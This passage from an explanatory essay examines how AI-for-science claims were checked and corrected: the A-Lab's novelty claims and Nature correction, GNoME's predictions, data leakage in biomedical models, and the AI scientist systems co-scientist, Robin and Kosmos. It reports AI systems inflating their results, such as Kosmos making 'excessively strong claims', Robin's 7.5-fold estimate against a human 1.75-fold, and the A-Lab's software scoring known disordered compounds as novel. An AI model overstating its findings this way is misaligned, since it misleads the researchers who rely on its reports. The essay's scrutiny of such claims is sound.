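Many of the 36 compounds had more than one error, and only one had none. Leeman and colleagues used the 24 cases of unproven order to estimate that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that the staff had made by hand, shows how the second and third errors arise. The Materials Project predicted a crystal with the same basic structure as table salt, in which magnesium and nickel each occupy their own positions. That arrangement should produce a peak that is absent in the disordered version, where the two metals share positions at random. For a layer spacing of 4.203 ångströms and X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the formula puts the peak at about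 21.1°. The measured pattern has no peak there. The A-Lab team had fitted the pattern with a disordered structure but still counted the predicted compound as a success.

The size of the repeating unit also suggests an ordinary mixture. The unit is 4.214 ångströms across in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture its size changes roughly in proportion to the composition. The sample's 4.203 ångströms therefore implies about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made a member of a well-known series of magnesium–nickel oxides.

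Entropy probably explains why the metals did not order. The A-Lab team had calculated that forming the ordered compound from the two separate oxides would release only 11 meV per atom. At the recipe's temperature of 1,000 °C, completely random mixing of magnesium and nickel atoms in a 3:1 ratio lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom. This figure is idealised, but it shows how a calculation at absolute zero can favour an ordered arrangement that is unlikely to form in a furnace.

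Five other products were versions of lead–antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s. They were related to Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. The critics agreed that the A-Lab had probably made three compounds as predicted, but other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, and one was a natural mineral.

The evidence against ordering varied in strength. For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak rules out the predicted structure. For some of the lead–antimony oxides, X-rays could hardly have detected any ordering. In another case, the distinguishing peak lies at 9.3°, below the 10° at which the A-Lab's scans began. The critics therefore defeated the claim by showing that the A-Lab's evidence did not establish any new compound, but they did not prove that every product was disordered. They also acknowledged that their fits could be improved, because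 they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs.

### The laboratory's reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he believed confirmed the compounds. Chemistry World reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. His response did not answer the objection about novelty. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal, but agreed that the AI had wrongly treated substituted versions of the same compound as new compounds.

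*Nature* published *Author Correction* on January 19, 2026, almost 26 months after the original paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that people had misinterpreted their claims of novelty, and that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. After refitting the patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the other 40 successes and classed four as inconclusive. Specialists reviewed the new analysis.

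The success rate therefore fell from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets. The team also changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". The critics' table also had 36 compounds, but the set was different because it included the two that staff had made by hand and left out the seven low-purity products.

The explanation about misinterpretation is hard to reconcile with the original paper. That paper described the targets as new to the laboratory, but added in the same sentence that 52 had no previous synthesis reports. It also stated that the team had verified their novelty against experimental sources, so readers who took "novel" to mean new to science had understood it correctly.

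The supplement to the corrected paper lists earlier research on each target. Of the 42 compounds it does not list as failures, 38 have a published report of the same or a closely related composition. For Mg₃NiO₄, Szymanski and colleagues cite a 1992 study of the same mixture in disordered form.

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) now largely matches its critics' view on novelty but still defines success differently. It counts a target as made if the product is either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard Mg₃NiO₄ is a success, although chemists had made it decades earlier. The standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can follow and improve recipes, but not for claiming a discovery when only the ordering would have made the compound new.

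The paper's evidence that machines could do the physical work has held up much better than its evidence that they could interpret the results. The A-Lab ran for 17 days, and its recipe-improving algorithm raised the yield of nine targets, six of which had no yield at first. People still refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and took over the X-ray analysis when the automatic fit was poor.

The original claim also still appears in some places despite the correction. For example, the copy of the corrected paper in the archive PubMed Central has a short summary crediting the A-Lab with "41 novel compounds".

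### GNoME's predictions

GNoME's developers described their results as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Cheetham and Seshadri objected that GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds rather than materials. In their field, they wrote, a compound becomes a material once it has shown some useful function, and nobody had shown one for the 384,870 structures.

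They first checked 250 of the 2,047 entries in a public collection of GNoME's predictions for obvious problems. The 250 were not chosen at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. They then picked ten structures at random from the full database and found a known compound with a closely related structure for every one. Ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the database were entirely new structure types, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. A new composition in a familiar structure can also be a real discovery, although many of these ten differed from known compounds only by an unlikely ordering of atoms.

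One of the ten, Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, has essentially the same formula as the known compound Zr₄Ir₂N, though its five elements make it look exotic. Hafnium and zirconium are so alike chemically that they would almost certainly share positions, and niobium would probably share them too. Treating the three as one metal, M, reduces the formula to M₄Ir₂N.

Examples like this weaken one argument for GNoME's originality. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reports that the developers trained the model on crystals with up to four elements and found that it could predict crystals with five or six. An outside chemist told Axios that this ability to go beyond the training data is useful. But a prediction with six elements may be less original than it appears if several of them are interchangeable.

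Statistics for the whole database suggest that artificial ordering is widespread. Crystallographers classify crystals by symmetry into 230 *space groups*. The two most common groups account for about 16% of known inorganic structures but only 2% of GNoME's stable ones. About a third of GNoME's structures fall into four low-symmetry groups that are much rarer among known crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute most of this difference to the model's tendency to place similar atoms in separate positions, which lowers the symmetry. The figures do not show exactly how many of the predicted compounds would be disordered.

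Some predictions are also impractical. About 11% of the compounds in the database (41,667) contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium and plutonium. Chemists can obtain actinium only in tiny amounts, and its compounds usually have the same structures as those of lanthanum, which is much easier to study.

There is better evidence that GNoME's stability calculations can be useful. Aykol (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher, reported in a presentation that experimenters had already made 736 of the predicted structures. Leeman and colleagues, who criticised the A-Lab, accepted that later discoveries of compounds GNoME had predicted from a 2021 copy of the ICSD count in its favour. Aykol also described a separate team that had made new four-element chlorides using GNoME's stability values to guide its experiments. The 736 structures are about 0.2% of those predicted to be stable,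 but this is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers worked with a laboratory to make one of its proposals, the tantalum–chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and found that the metals were disordered. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued in a preprint that the product was a compound first reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. By then the critique of the A-Lab had been public for about a year.

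### What a decisive check requires

How hard it is to check a new crystal depends on which part of the claim is in doubt. A chemist can search databases for earlier reports without lab work. Refitting an X-ray pattern with known alternatives takes specialist skill, but the critics used the same refinement software as the A-Lab. Proving that atoms are ordered may require a longer X-ray scan, neutron diffraction, or a single crystal large enough to measure on its own. Chemists also need to measure the composition, because a powder containing several compounds can produce a misleading pattern.

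Researchers found most of the errors in the A-Lab paper without new experiments. Leeman and colleagues submitted their analysis two months after the paper appeared, and *PRX Energy* published it in March 2024. *Nature* took almost two more years to publish the correction. OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems, which was easy to check, lasted about a day. The comparison supports the idea that inflated claims survive longer when checking takes expertise, but the slow correction added much more delay than the scientific work did.

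*Nature*'s referees did not prevent the problem. The journal received the A-Lab paper in May 2023 and accepted it in October. A full check would have meant searching for earlier reports of 58 compounds and refitting about 40 X-ray patterns, work that took seven critics and filled a 29-page article. Referees rarely redo an analysis on that scale. The paper also combined robotics, machine learning and crystallography, so a referee well qualified to judge one part could have missed errors in another. But some of the bad fits were obvious from the published graphs. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the analysis was at a "completely novice human level".

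Checking GNoME's predictions by experiment would be a far larger task. The A-Lab attempted 57 of the targets in its corrected paper in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need more than 300 years to attempt all 384,870 stable structures, not counting tests of whether the products were useful. Researchers can therefore test only a small fraction, and better filters for disorder and for earlier reports would help them choose more productively.

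The critics recommended that predictions account for disorder and that laboratories compare every supposed new compound with known alternatives. Szymanski and colleagues now suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to autonomous laboratories, which would help establish what a powder contains. The A-Lab's newer work includes battery materials, which Recatala Gomez (2026) discusses in *A-Lab*, an October 2026 conference talk. Importance is easier to test directly in battery research, because researchers can measure how much charge a material stores even if they disagree about whether it is new.

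## Machine-learning predictions from biomedical data

The A-Lab's software gave good scores to X-ray fits that turned out to be wrong. Machine-learning studies in biomedicine have a similar weakness. They usually report how well a model did on data it had not seen, and anyone with the data and code can recompute that score, so the claims look easy to verify. But the claim that matters may be that a blood test will detect cancer in new patients, and settling that takes a clinical study, however easy the score is to recompute.

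### Held-out tests and data leakage

Researchers usually test a model by splitting their data in two. They train the model on one part, the training set, and score its predictions on the other, the *held-out* test set. A model that has only memorised its training examples should do badly on the test set.

Data leakage defeats this safeguard by letting test information into the training. Suppose half the blood samples in a study come from people with cancer, and nothing in the blood reveals the disease. Of 100 test samples, 40 come from patients who also gave a sample to the training set. The model matches those patients to their earlier samples by some quirk of their blood and gets all 40 right. It guesses on the other 60 and gets about 30 right, for a score of about 70%. On new patients it would score about 50%. A larger test set with the same overlap would only make the 70% look more certain.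 In Ioannidis's formula, this kind of error adds to the bias *u*.

Leakage is common. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan first compiled evidence of it in hundreds of papers from 17 disciplines. Their 2024 update, in Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, raised the count to about 650 papers (648, according to McGreivy's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*) in 30 disciplines. Kapoor and Narayanan think the true number is far higher, because researchers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the studies they sample. Most of the 30 disciplines are medical, but this may only mean that medical researchers check one another's work more carefully.

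Finding leakage takes much less work than repeating a medical study, but it requires data that outsiders often can't get. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a survey of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request; 93% did not.

### Microbial DNA in tumours

The best-known failure of this kind used public data. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), a *Nature* paper by Poore, Knight and colleagues, reported that most major types of cancer have a distinctive mix of microbes. The team searched about 18,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection covering 33 cancers, for genetic material from bacteria and viruses. They trained models to tell the cancers apart by their microbes, and most were 95% to 100% accurate. The paper's claims about medical use were fairly cautious, and it concluded that a blood test for cancer "warrants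 further exploration".

Some of the microbes used to identify cancers made no biological sense. The most important one for a cancer of the adrenal gland was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two errors, either of which they considered enough to invalidate the findings.

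First, the original team had counted human DNA as bacterial. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and nearly all the fragments from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues began with the fragments that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome, but such software misses many human fragments. An average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample remained in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked. The original team compared the remaining fragments with a database of microbial genomes, some of which contained stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so human fragments could match only bacteria. As a result, the team counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder sample, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

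The second error arose in normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between batches of samples. It gave samples of the same cancer similar artificial values, even for microbes that nobody had detected. None of the 79 adrenal tumours contained any *Hepandensovirus*, but after normalisation 71 of them had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples in the dataset of 17,625 had a value that low. A model could pick out most adrenal tumours from that number alone.

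To find out how much accuracy this error could produce, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero. They filled in the normalised values and ran the original team's code. The models correctly identified a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and rejected a median of 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 did at least as well as the published versions. A held-out test could not have exposed the problem, because normalisation had marked the test samples the same way as the training samples.

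Knight's group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, arguing that the signals survived improved methods. *Nature* sent the dispute to expert reviewers and retracted the original paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors (Retraction Watch, *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA*, 2024). Knight accepted that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true (Becker's Hospital Review, *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*).

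Two other researchers, Austin and Korem, later argued that even when a microbe has almost no fragments, normalisation can legitimately give it values that differ between diseases. This is possible in principle, because a zero is stronger evidence that the microbe is absent in a sample with many fragments than in one with few. Salzberg's *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025) said they had misrepresented the critique, on which he was a senior author. Even if Austin and Korem are right about normalisation, the counts being normalised came largely from mislabelled human DNA.

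By the time of the retraction, other papers had cited the study 610 times, a start-up, Micronoma, had formed around it, and more than a dozen studies had reused its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of those studies, which predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from tumour microbes, after an updated analysis failed to reproduce the results (*Retraction Note*). Another journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of survival in adrenal cancer. Some microbes do cause cancer, such as the papillomavirus behind most cervical cancer, but a 2025 analysis of 5,734 samples from 25 cancers, led by Salzberg's laboratory, found few other links (ecancer, *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*).

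Salzberg told Retraction Watch that his team had spotted huge mistakes "almost right away", but its critique appeared more than three and a half years after the original paper. The delay was therefore probably due less to the difficulty of the analysis than to how long it took people with the right expertise to look. Refuting the claim required only computing and specialist knowledge, whereas confirming that a blood test worked would have required samples from many new patients.

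### Enzyme functions

Leakage can also make existing knowledge look like a discovery. Biologists do not know what 30% to 70% of the proteins in a typical genome do, and finding out usually takes years of experiments. DeepECTransformer, a deep-learning model, predicted the functions of more than 450 such proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. It assigns each enzyme an EC number, a four-part code that runs from the broad type of reaction to the most specific description. Its developers tested three of the predictions in the laboratory and reported that all three were correct.

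de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions by hand against databases and published experiments:

| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 245 | 54% |
| Correct, but the database already listed the function | 136 | 30% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry | 27 | 6% |
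| Correct and missing from the database | 3 | 1% |

The protein database UniProt listed exactly the same EC number for 121 of the 136 known functions, and 87% of those entries were in the version the developers used to build the training data. The training data therefore already contained the answers for many of the supposedly unknown proteins. Published papers also supported the three functions missing from the database.

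A specialist could spot many of the errors without an experiment. The model labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* does not produce. It labelled 12 others as histidine kinases, although none resembles that family. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that when the model could not tell proteins apart, it defaulted to labels common in its training data.

The three laboratory tests were less decisive than they seemed. One protein, YciO, carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job in *E. coli*. Experiments in living cells had already shown that YciO does not have that enzyme's function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted the prediction for the second protein and classed the third as uncertain. A test-tube assay is a quick and objective way to check whether a protein can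 carry out a reaction, but it doesn't establish that the protein does so in the cell.

The 54% error rate applies to one model, tested on proteins for which easier methods had already failed. The same model could be much more accurate on enzymes that closely resemble known ones. Developers usually measure accuracy on enzymes whose functions are already known, so a good score is weak evidence of accuracy on proteins of a kind nobody has studied.

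### Gene changes and simple baselines

A test without leakage can still overstate a model's ability if the model is compared with weak baselines. In a *perturbation* experiment, biologists raise or lower a gene's activity in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot test every combination of genes, so several groups have trained large deep-learning models to predict the results.

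Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models that predict the effects of changing genes with deliberately simple formulas. One formula predicts the effect of changing two genes by adding their separate effects. If changing gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and changing gene B raises it by 1, the formula predicts that changing both will raise it by 3. They trained the models on 100 single-gene changes and 62 pairs, then tested them on 62 other pairs. All seven made larger errors than the additive formula, which used no data on pairs. In tests on single genes absent from the training data, none of the models consistently beat a formula that predicts the same average result for every gene.

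Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues think that some of the models' developers compared them with baselines that were too easy to beat. For example, one linear model in an earlier paper appears to have predicted no change for any new gene. McGreivy and a colleague found the same problem in physics, where 60 of 76 papers claiming that AI solved the equations of fluid flow better than a standard method had used a weak baseline.

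The benchmark covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and its measures of error have been criticized. The criticism is reasonable because most genes barely respond to any one change, so a formula that ignores which gene was changed can still have a small average error. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* used 14 datasets to test how well 13 measures distinguish good predictions from bad ones. Several common measures often did this poorly. With better measures, deep-learning models beat the average and linear formulas, and sometimes the additive formula too.

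But a poor measure can also make deep-learning models look better than they are. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including three simple baselines, on cells from people who were not in the training data. In one test, every model's predicted changes in gene activity correlated above 0.9 with the measured changes. However, the models' lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the real lists by only about 35%. A biologist choosing which genes to study next would care more about the overlap.

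The dispute was still open in late 2026. *OCCAM* (2026) reported in November that its model led other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons, but in only 5 once simple baselines were included. The same month, *The Delta Gap* (2026) reported that a trivial linear method outperformed every deep-learning variant tested on one dataset. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, judges that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use.

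The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has tried to settle such questions with an annual contest. Arc acknowledges in its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* that models did not consistently beat naive baselines in the first year. One of the three scores also rose when a team exaggerated the size of its predicted effects. gmdbioinformatics (2025) reported in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some random data, suitably transformed, outscored the top models.

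For 2026, Arc doubled the number of measures to six and required predictions for cell lines whose responses it had kept secret. Illumina, a DNA-sequencing company, won in November. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top seven entries all drew on real experiments. This fits Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' finding that the most accurate method was a linear model given data from earlier perturbation experiments.

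### Predictions about the whole genome

Arc can run its contest because it can afford the experiments whose results it asks teams to predict. Salzberg doubts that anyone will do the same for models of DNA, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome and Arc's Evo 2. Their developers say the models can predict the effects of mutations nobody has observed. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism* (2026), Salzberg called such claims "largely unfalsifiable". The human genome has 3 billion letters, so billions of mutations are possible, and checking even a few requires slow, expensive experiments. Salzberg thinks nobody has a reason to pay for them, and adds that nobody had independently verified the predictions in the recent papers.

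He also finds the claims biologically implausible. Heart cells and neurons contain the same DNA but behave very differently, so DNA alone cannot determine what a gene will do. This objection is weaker against a model that also learns from measurements from particular cell types.

Salzberg is right that testing any one prediction can be expensive, but "unfalsifiable" goes too far. Each letter can change into three others, which gives about 9 billion single-letter mutations, but a sceptic needs to test only a sample. Accuracy measured on 1,000 randomly chosen mutations would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure. Deciding what to measure is harder. Researchers can test how a mutation affects gene activity in laboratory cells far more cheaply than they can establish whether it makes people ill, but a model that accurately predicts gene activity may not accurately predict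 illness.

Some scientists are less dismissive than Salzberg. Sandwalk (2026) quotes the computational biologist Peter Koo, who called AlphaGenome "an engineering marvel", and Mark Gerstein of Yale, who expected to use it but said "This is not AlphaFold". Blekhman (2026) is closer to Salzberg, writing in *Seven points on the current state of AI in genomics* that DNA models have grown enormously but have not yet yielded much biological insight.

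The developers' best answer is to test predictions against experiments the models have not seen. Arc Institute argues in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) that the field can learn how far it has to go only by measuring its progress in public. That contest covers predictions about cells and does not test Evo 2, but developers could test DNA models the same way.

*A safety-centric perspective on innovation and risk*, by Hassan, Anžel and colleagues, lists AI-generated CRISPR systems and the first viable AI-designed phage genomes. The claim that a phage genome works is one of the easier claims in biology to verify, because a laboratory can check whether the virus grows. But a phage that grows is no evidence that a model can tell which of a patient's mutations causes a disease.

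## Biomedical hypotheses from AI scientist systems

Researchers can score a prediction about gene activity as soon as they have the measurements, but they have to run an experiment to test a new idea about what causes a disease or which drug might treat it. AI scientist systems produce ideas of this second kind. These programs are built on language models, and they propose hypotheses, analyse data or plan experiments with little human direction. Three prominent examples are Google's AI co-scientist, Robin from the research laboratory FutureHouse, and Kosmos from Edison Scientific. Laboratory tests have supported some of the drug ideas from the co-scientist and Robin, but those tests used cells in dishes, while some of the announcements were about treatments.

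### How the systems choose a hypothesis

The AI co-scientist consists of several agents that run on Google's Gemini models and do different jobs. A scientist gives them a research goal. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the cycle that follows, in which such systems generate, criticise, rewrite and rank hypotheses, and plan experiments.

The ranking works like a chess league. Two hypotheses meet, a language model judges which is better, and the winner's Elo rating rises while the loser's falls. If the ratings are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected chance that A wins is:

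1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. The system then writes new versions of the strongest hypotheses and enters them too.

An Elo rating measures how often a model picks a hypothesis over others, so a persuasive false hypothesis can score as high as a true one. Because the co-scientist does not run experiments, only laboratory researchers can test its hypotheses against nature.

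### The leukaemia and liver results

Google has showcased three results from the co-scientist. In the first, researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Scientists reviewed the suggestions, chose some and tested them on leukaemia cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. They reported that drugs from the list inhibited the cells, and also tested combinations.

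The second result concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system proposed three epigenetic targets, which are parts of the machinery that turns a cell's genes on or off without altering its DNA. Researchers tested drugs that act on the suggested targets, using organoids (tiny clusters of human liver cells), and reported less scarring.

These experiments were real but small. A drug that works in a dish may never reach the diseased tissue at a safe dose, and neither test could show that a patient would benefit. *The Calibration Turn* proposes wording that such evidence would justify: "the system generated candidates that received in vitro support in expert-guided settings". "Expert-guided" matters because experts picked the leukaemia drugs from the system's list, so the result partly reflects their judgement.

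David Gerard, a critic of the AI industry, questioned whether the liver result was new. According to ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), he pointed out that scientists had already studied the drugs as treatments for liver fibrosis. Google claimed to have found new targets, but a target is less surprising if researchers were already trying a drug that acts on it. Gerard's objection does not affect the organoid measurements, and a literature search could settle it.

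### Gene transfer between bacteria

In the third showcase, the researchers already knew the answer. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. In 2023 they found that these elements build their own capsids, the heads of virus particles, but not the tails that particles need to infect anything. Imperial's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* describes later experiments showing that the heads attach to tails from unrelated phages, sometimes of different species. The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter, so a tail from another phage can carry the DNA into a new bacterial species.

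The team gave the co-scientist the question while those experiments were still unpublished. The team had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The system produced the same explanation in two days, along with other hypotheses. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

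Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* quotes the BBC's report that the hypothesis was unique to the team and "had not been published anywhere else". New Scientist then reported that Google's AI co-scientist had received a 2023 paper by the same team about how the genetic elements involved take phage tails to spread. By March 17, 2025, a reader had quoted the New Scientist passage under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025).

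The 2023 paper disclosed that the elements take tails from phages, but at the time the team thought an element could take them only from phages infecting the same cell. The team later learned that the elements can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The co-scientist therefore had to drop a restriction that the team had accepted. It may have reasoned past the restriction or simply missed it, which New Scientist suggested as one explanation. Penadés accepted that all the pieces had already been published and credited the system with putting them together.

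Combining scattered findings is useful, but it is a much smaller achievement than solving a ten-year mystery in two days. Those ten years included the laboratory work that showed the answer was right, which the system did not do. The claim that nobody had published the complete hypothesis was defensible. But the AI's contribution was overstated, as anyone who read the 2023 paper could have seen.

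Testing a system on unpublished findings is a good method because researchers have already done the experiments needed to check its hypotheses. But Penadés's team chose the topic itself, and one success doesn't show how often the system is right. A stronger test would give the system the questions behind dozens of unpublished results from many laboratories and count how often its top-ranked hypothesis was correct.

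### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse's Robin also analyses the data from the experiments it suggests. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms and had a language model compare them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells at the back of the eye that clears away debris by swallowing it. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more. It then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs, which it ranked in the same way.

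People tested the top five candidates by treating RPE cells with each one for an hour, adding beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measuring the glow three hours later. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, but the staff used beads because those were available. One candidate, Y-27632, worked. It blocks an enzyme called ROCK. In a second round of ten drugs, the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

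Robin calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment gave 1.75-fold. Such estimates depend on the cut-offs analysts choose to separate the signals of single living cells from those of debris, clumps and dead cells. Ghareeb and colleagues reported both figures, but they led with 7.5 and left the details of the human analysis to a supplement. By the time *Nature* published the study in May 2026, Robin's figure had fallen to 1.89, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, while the human figure was still 1.75.

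The claims about medicine went further beyond the evidence. In the preprint's abstract, the team said it had identified "a novel treatment" for the disease, although it had tested only cells. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote that Robin could propose and pre-clinically validate "novel treatments for any human disease". FutureHouse had laboratory results for one disease and untested hypotheses for ten others. Within this one announcement, the claims that were hardest to check were the most overstated, as the hypothesis about verification difficulty predicts.

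Robin's proposal was also less original than it first appeared. Its literature search had found a paper showing that the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in sluggish RPE cells from human donors, and other researchers had proposed ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration. Ghareeb and colleagues claim that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form before, and that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for it because of their effect on phagocytosis. The first claim is less impressive because an earlier study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had tested ripasudil on RPE cells and linked their inflammation to macular degeneration, though it did not concern phagocytosis.

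Robin's developers were more modest in interviews. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that they did not consider the finding a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect because he took it to mean that people believed the idea.

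People chose the disease, changed the test material and told Robin what kind of analysis to run, although FutureHouse described the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven. According to the preprint, Robin's data-analysis agent also relies heavily on instructions written by experts. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that people still specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success in Robin, Kosmos and similar projects.

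### Kosmos and its accuracy by type of statement

Kosmos allows a cleaner comparison because a single system made both the easily checked claims and the harder ones. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective. It spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing further tasks, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or a piece of code. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

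Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts did not see the code or citations behind the statements. They marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result.

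| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis (interpretation of the two) | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The counts are the whole numbers that fit the published percentages and add up to 102. Accuracy was lowest for synthesis statements, which are also the hardest to check. An expert can rerun an analysis or look up a paper, but has to use judgement to assess an interpretation. The small difference between data analysis and literature could easily be due to chance. If the statements were independent, a gap as large as the one between synthesis and the other statements would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, statements from the same report are not fully independent, and with only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy for synthesis could plausibly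 be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

This result fits the hypothesis but does not show that the difficulty of checking caused the errors. Interpretation may be harder to get right, and two experts are more likely to disagree about it. The procedure also helped Kosmos a little, because when an expert was unsure due to a malformed or incomplete statement, the team clarified the statement and asked again.

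The experts' observations provide more direct evidence of inflation. Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos "tends to make excessively strong claims", and they think it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. In one run, Kosmos analysed brain chemicals from 17 mice to find out why cooling protects the brain. Its measurements matched an unpublished human analysis almost perfectly, but it then concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. The data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, so they could not rule out new production.

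A typical Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives of about 25 claims each. At the average accuracy, about five of those 25 claims would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to find the wrong ones reliably, so experts have to check a long list of claims by hand.

The paper's best-known figure is even harder to verify. Seven academic groups estimated that the findings from one run would have taken them 6.1 months on average. The team also estimated 4.1 months by allowing 15 minutes for each paper read and two hours for each data analysis. Only the higher figure appears in the abstract. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how a person would have done the work, and a person might have reached the same finding after reading far fewer than 1,500 papers.

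### Whether AI can judge scientific claims

The co-scientist and Robin both use language models to decide which ideas deserve an experiment. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested how well models do this. They took research puzzles from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing those in the preprints. The preprints' authors then rated the AI hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

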